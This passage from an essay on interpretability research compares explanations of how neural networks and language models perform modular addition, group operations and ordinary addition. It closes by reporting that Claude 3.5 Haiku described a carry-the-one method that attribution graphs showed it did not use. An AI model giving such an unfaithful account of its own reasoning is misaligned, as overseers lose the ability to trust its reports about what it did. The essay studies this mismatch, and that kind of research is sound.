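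*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one procedure. The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory that lets people work out a number from its remainders. Suppose a positive whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on. The second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 that is in both lists.

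McCracken and colleagues propose that each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers and that the network outputs the number the groups have in common. When a frequency and the modulus share a factor, the groups can be exact, like the series above. A prime modulus such as 59 has no such factors, so its groups, which McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets, have no sharp boundaries. A neuron responds most strongly to one number and more weakly to others, depending on how many steps away they are on the circle.

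This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention on a wide range of moduli, and found this pattern in all three. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact groups. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks similarly, with waves at different frequencies combined by majority vote. This also fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that a single circle got some pairs wrong until others were added.

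At this level, the remainder account doesn't contradict the clock or the pizza. McCracken and colleagues write that very different clock and pizza circuits could carry out the same abstract algorithm. The schema DNA → RNA → protein likewise fitted both Watson's holes and Crick's adaptors. The remainder account is a how-plausibly schema for networks that place numbers on circles. It has passed tests on many networks, but McCracken and colleagues can't yet explain why some networks use every possible frequency, while those with an added layer or a trainable embedding use only a handful.

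Several of the same researchers made a stronger claim later that year. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) say that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency, before the activation function is applied. These inputs would lie on a circle if the attention heads had already added the angles, as in Zhong and colleagues' version of the clock, but would fill a disc if the heads had only averaged the points. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock, the inputs filled a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of their variation.

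Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared hundreds of networks by finding the pair of numbers (a, b) that activated each neuron most. In networks with fixed or learned attention, a and b were equal or nearly equal for most neurons. This pattern did not appear in networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

They also found evidence that the two kinds of network differ. When they repeated Zhong and colleagues' measurements on every possible input instead of a small sample, neither measurement always distinguished the two kinds, but by their own statistical classification the difference in gradient symmetry was very strong. They also found that some neurons in the learned-attention networks do receive a wave in a + b, which they take to mean that attention acts as a weak form of multiplication.

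This seems to refute the claim that the attention heads finish adding the angles before the neurons begin. Nanda and colleagues had said only that the heads and neurons do the addition between them, and the new results don't affect their evidence about the neurons' output. The published networks also still differ in behaviour, since the right answer's logit depends strongly on a − b in the pizza and much less in the clock. Two networks can start from the same disc and process it differently afterwards. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers, but that choice doesn't affect whether both networks pass a disc to their neurons.

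The choice of mathematical tool can also make one mechanism look like two. Networks can learn modular multiplication, and for some time their weights seemed to contain every frequency, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. With the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5, the same as the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7.

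### Networks that combine rearrangements

The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is roughly a set with a reversible rule for combining any two members into a third. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order usually matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock to groups in general. Mathematicians can represent each member of a group by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the members they stand for. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. To score a candidate c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal, a total called the trace. For the right answer the matrices cancel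 out, which gives the largest possible trace. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues tested their explanation on a network with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two of the group's basic matrix representations, called "sign" and "standard", explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with this approximation reduced the loss on unseen pairs by 70%. They also found the same two representations in the embeddings and recovered the product matrices from the neurons' activations. Other networks, trained from different random seeds, used different representations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share the general algorithm but not the particular circuits.

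Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that the input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset, here a set of rearrangements with something in common. For example, every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps produce it. One neuron received +1 from the first rearrangement if it was even and −1 if it was odd, and the reverse from the second. The two inputs cancelled when both rearrangements were even or both odd. The neuron fired only when the first was even and the second odd, which makes the combined rearrangement odd.

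Other neurons responded similarly to where each object ends up. Each fired only when the answer didn't put a particular object in a particular place. There are 25 combinations of five objects and five places, and knowing which of them hold is enough to identify the answer, so the network doesn't need to multiply matrices.

The fit to the logits could not have separated these accounts. Suppose a network gives each candidate one point for every object it puts in the right place. With five objects, the right answer scores 5 and a candidate with two objects swapped scores 3. The trace for the standard representation is always one less, here 4 and 2. Subtracting 1 from every logit does not change the probabilities, so counting places and multiplying matrices predict identical behaviour. The coset account therefore also predicts the representations that Chughtai and colleagues found in the logits.

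Choosing between the explanations required evidence from inside the network, and both groups had some. Stander and colleagues used causal experiments modelled on Geiger's interchange interventions, but wrote that it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". Chughtai and colleagues could recover product matrices from the neurons, but that is also compatible with neurons that sort rearrangements into cosets, because anyone who knows where each object ends up can write down the matrix.

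In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to settle the matter by compact proof, which uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it. They built an idealised version of the network from the explanation and calculated how far the right answer's logit exceeded the others. They then calculated the most that any logit in the real network could differ from its idealised value. If the right answer leads by 8 in the idealised network and no logit differs by more than 3, it must still lead by at least 2 in the real one.

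Wu and colleagues could not turn the coset account into a compact proof because it had gaps. The account still seems well suited to such a proof, because if a neuron treats every member of a coset alike, the proof needs to check only one member. The account that worked combines the earlier ones. It uses sets of vectors that the group's matrices only shuffle among themselves, so it includes both the matrices and the cosets. Wu and colleagues proved a useful minimum accuracy for most of the networks they trained.

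The combined account is a how-plausibly account, and it is better supported than either of the accounts it draws on. It describes the actual weights accurately enough to support a proof, but the accuracy that the proof guarantees can be well below a network's real accuracy, and for some networks there was no useful guarantee. The coset account is also a how-plausibly account. It is incomplete, but its description of the neurons' inputs matches what Stander and colleagues observed. Chughtai and colleagues were right about which representations appear, but their claim that the neurons multiply matrices is now a how-possibly account.

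### How language models add

Language models learn to add ordinary numbers, along with thousands of other skills, from text that was not written to teach them addition. Researchers have given at least three explanations of how the models add.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers being within a certain range, and raise the logits of answers that fit the pattern. No single neuron works out the answer, but many together can make the correct answer the most likely one. Switching off the neurons for a pattern reduced accuracy more on sums that fit the pattern than on other sums. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a general algorithm.

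In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argue that language models use something like the clock. They found that the activations for a number trace out a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 gives 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 turns, so the answer ends in 5. The circle with period 100 gives 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of a turn, which corresponds to 95. When the researchers replaced activations with values from the fitted helix, the models behaved much as before.

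Anthropic's researchers studied the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. The researchers also checked each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the feature for a 6 plus a 9 was also active in text where the model had to add without being told to, such as when it had to work out the year of a journal's 36th volume.

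| Account | Models | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Llama 3 (two sizes), Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Neurons that respond to patterns, and the effect of switching them off | Whether the neurons belong to a more regular system |
| Helix | Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Replacing activations with values from the helix | How the model turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum |
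| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs, and features checked on 10,000 sums | How attention selects the digits |

The disagreement can't come entirely from studying different models, since the heuristics and helix accounts both cover Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. But the accounts conflict less than they seem to. The last-digit path does what a circle with period 10 would do, and the size-estimating path does what the line and the slow circle would do.

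Even the heuristics could be parts of the helix mechanism. A neuron might fire only when a wave with period 100, centred on 95, is above 80% of its peak. It would then fire for sums from 85 to 105. A researcher who sorts neurons by what activates them would call it a range heuristic, while one who fits waves to its activations would call it part of a circle. If the wave had a period of 10 instead, the neuron would fire for sums ending in 4, 5 or 6, which also looks like a heuristic.

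The two accounts still disagree about how the neurons are organised. If the bag of heuristics is right, the neurons are a loose collection, and the model should fail wherever too few of them apply. If the helix account is right, the neurons fit together in a regular way, and the model's mistakes should be regular too. For example, when the slow circle is imprecise, the answer should be off by ten or so but still have the right last digit. Sorting a model's wrong answers this way would be a fairly easy test.

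Some newer evidence favours a regular system, at least in one model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B reuses one base-10 mechanism to add months, weekdays and hours. The mechanism is built from circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To find the month four months after October, such a model would add 10 and 4 to get 14 and then convert that to February, instead of going round a circle of twelve. This reuse is easier to understand if the model has a general way to add, though a loose set of heuristics for ordinary sums could conceivably transfer in the same way. The same paper cautions that the word "mechanism" may suggest one self-contained unit where there are several interacting ones.

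The helix is a how-plausibly account of how these models represent numbers, because replacing real activations with it largely preserves the answers. It is only a how-possibly account of how they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model has a helix for each number and later one for the sum, but they don't know exactly how it gets from the first two to the third, so "manipulates the helices" is still partly a filler term. Zhong and colleagues show in much smaller networks that more than one procedure can use the same circles.

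The heuristics account gives a how-plausibly explanation of what many of the neurons respond to. Its claim that no general algorithm connects them is how-possibly, because it rests mainly on not having found one. The two-path account of Haiku is how-plausibly for 36 + 59 and similar sums. The features behave consistently across thousands of cases, but the account doesn't cover how attention selects the digits.

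When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. They found no sign of this in the attribution graph. The explanation and the graph probably differ because the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, while training separately shaped how it does them. The explanation is accurate for many people who add on paper, but as an account of Haiku it was only how-possibly, and the graph is good evidence that it is false.
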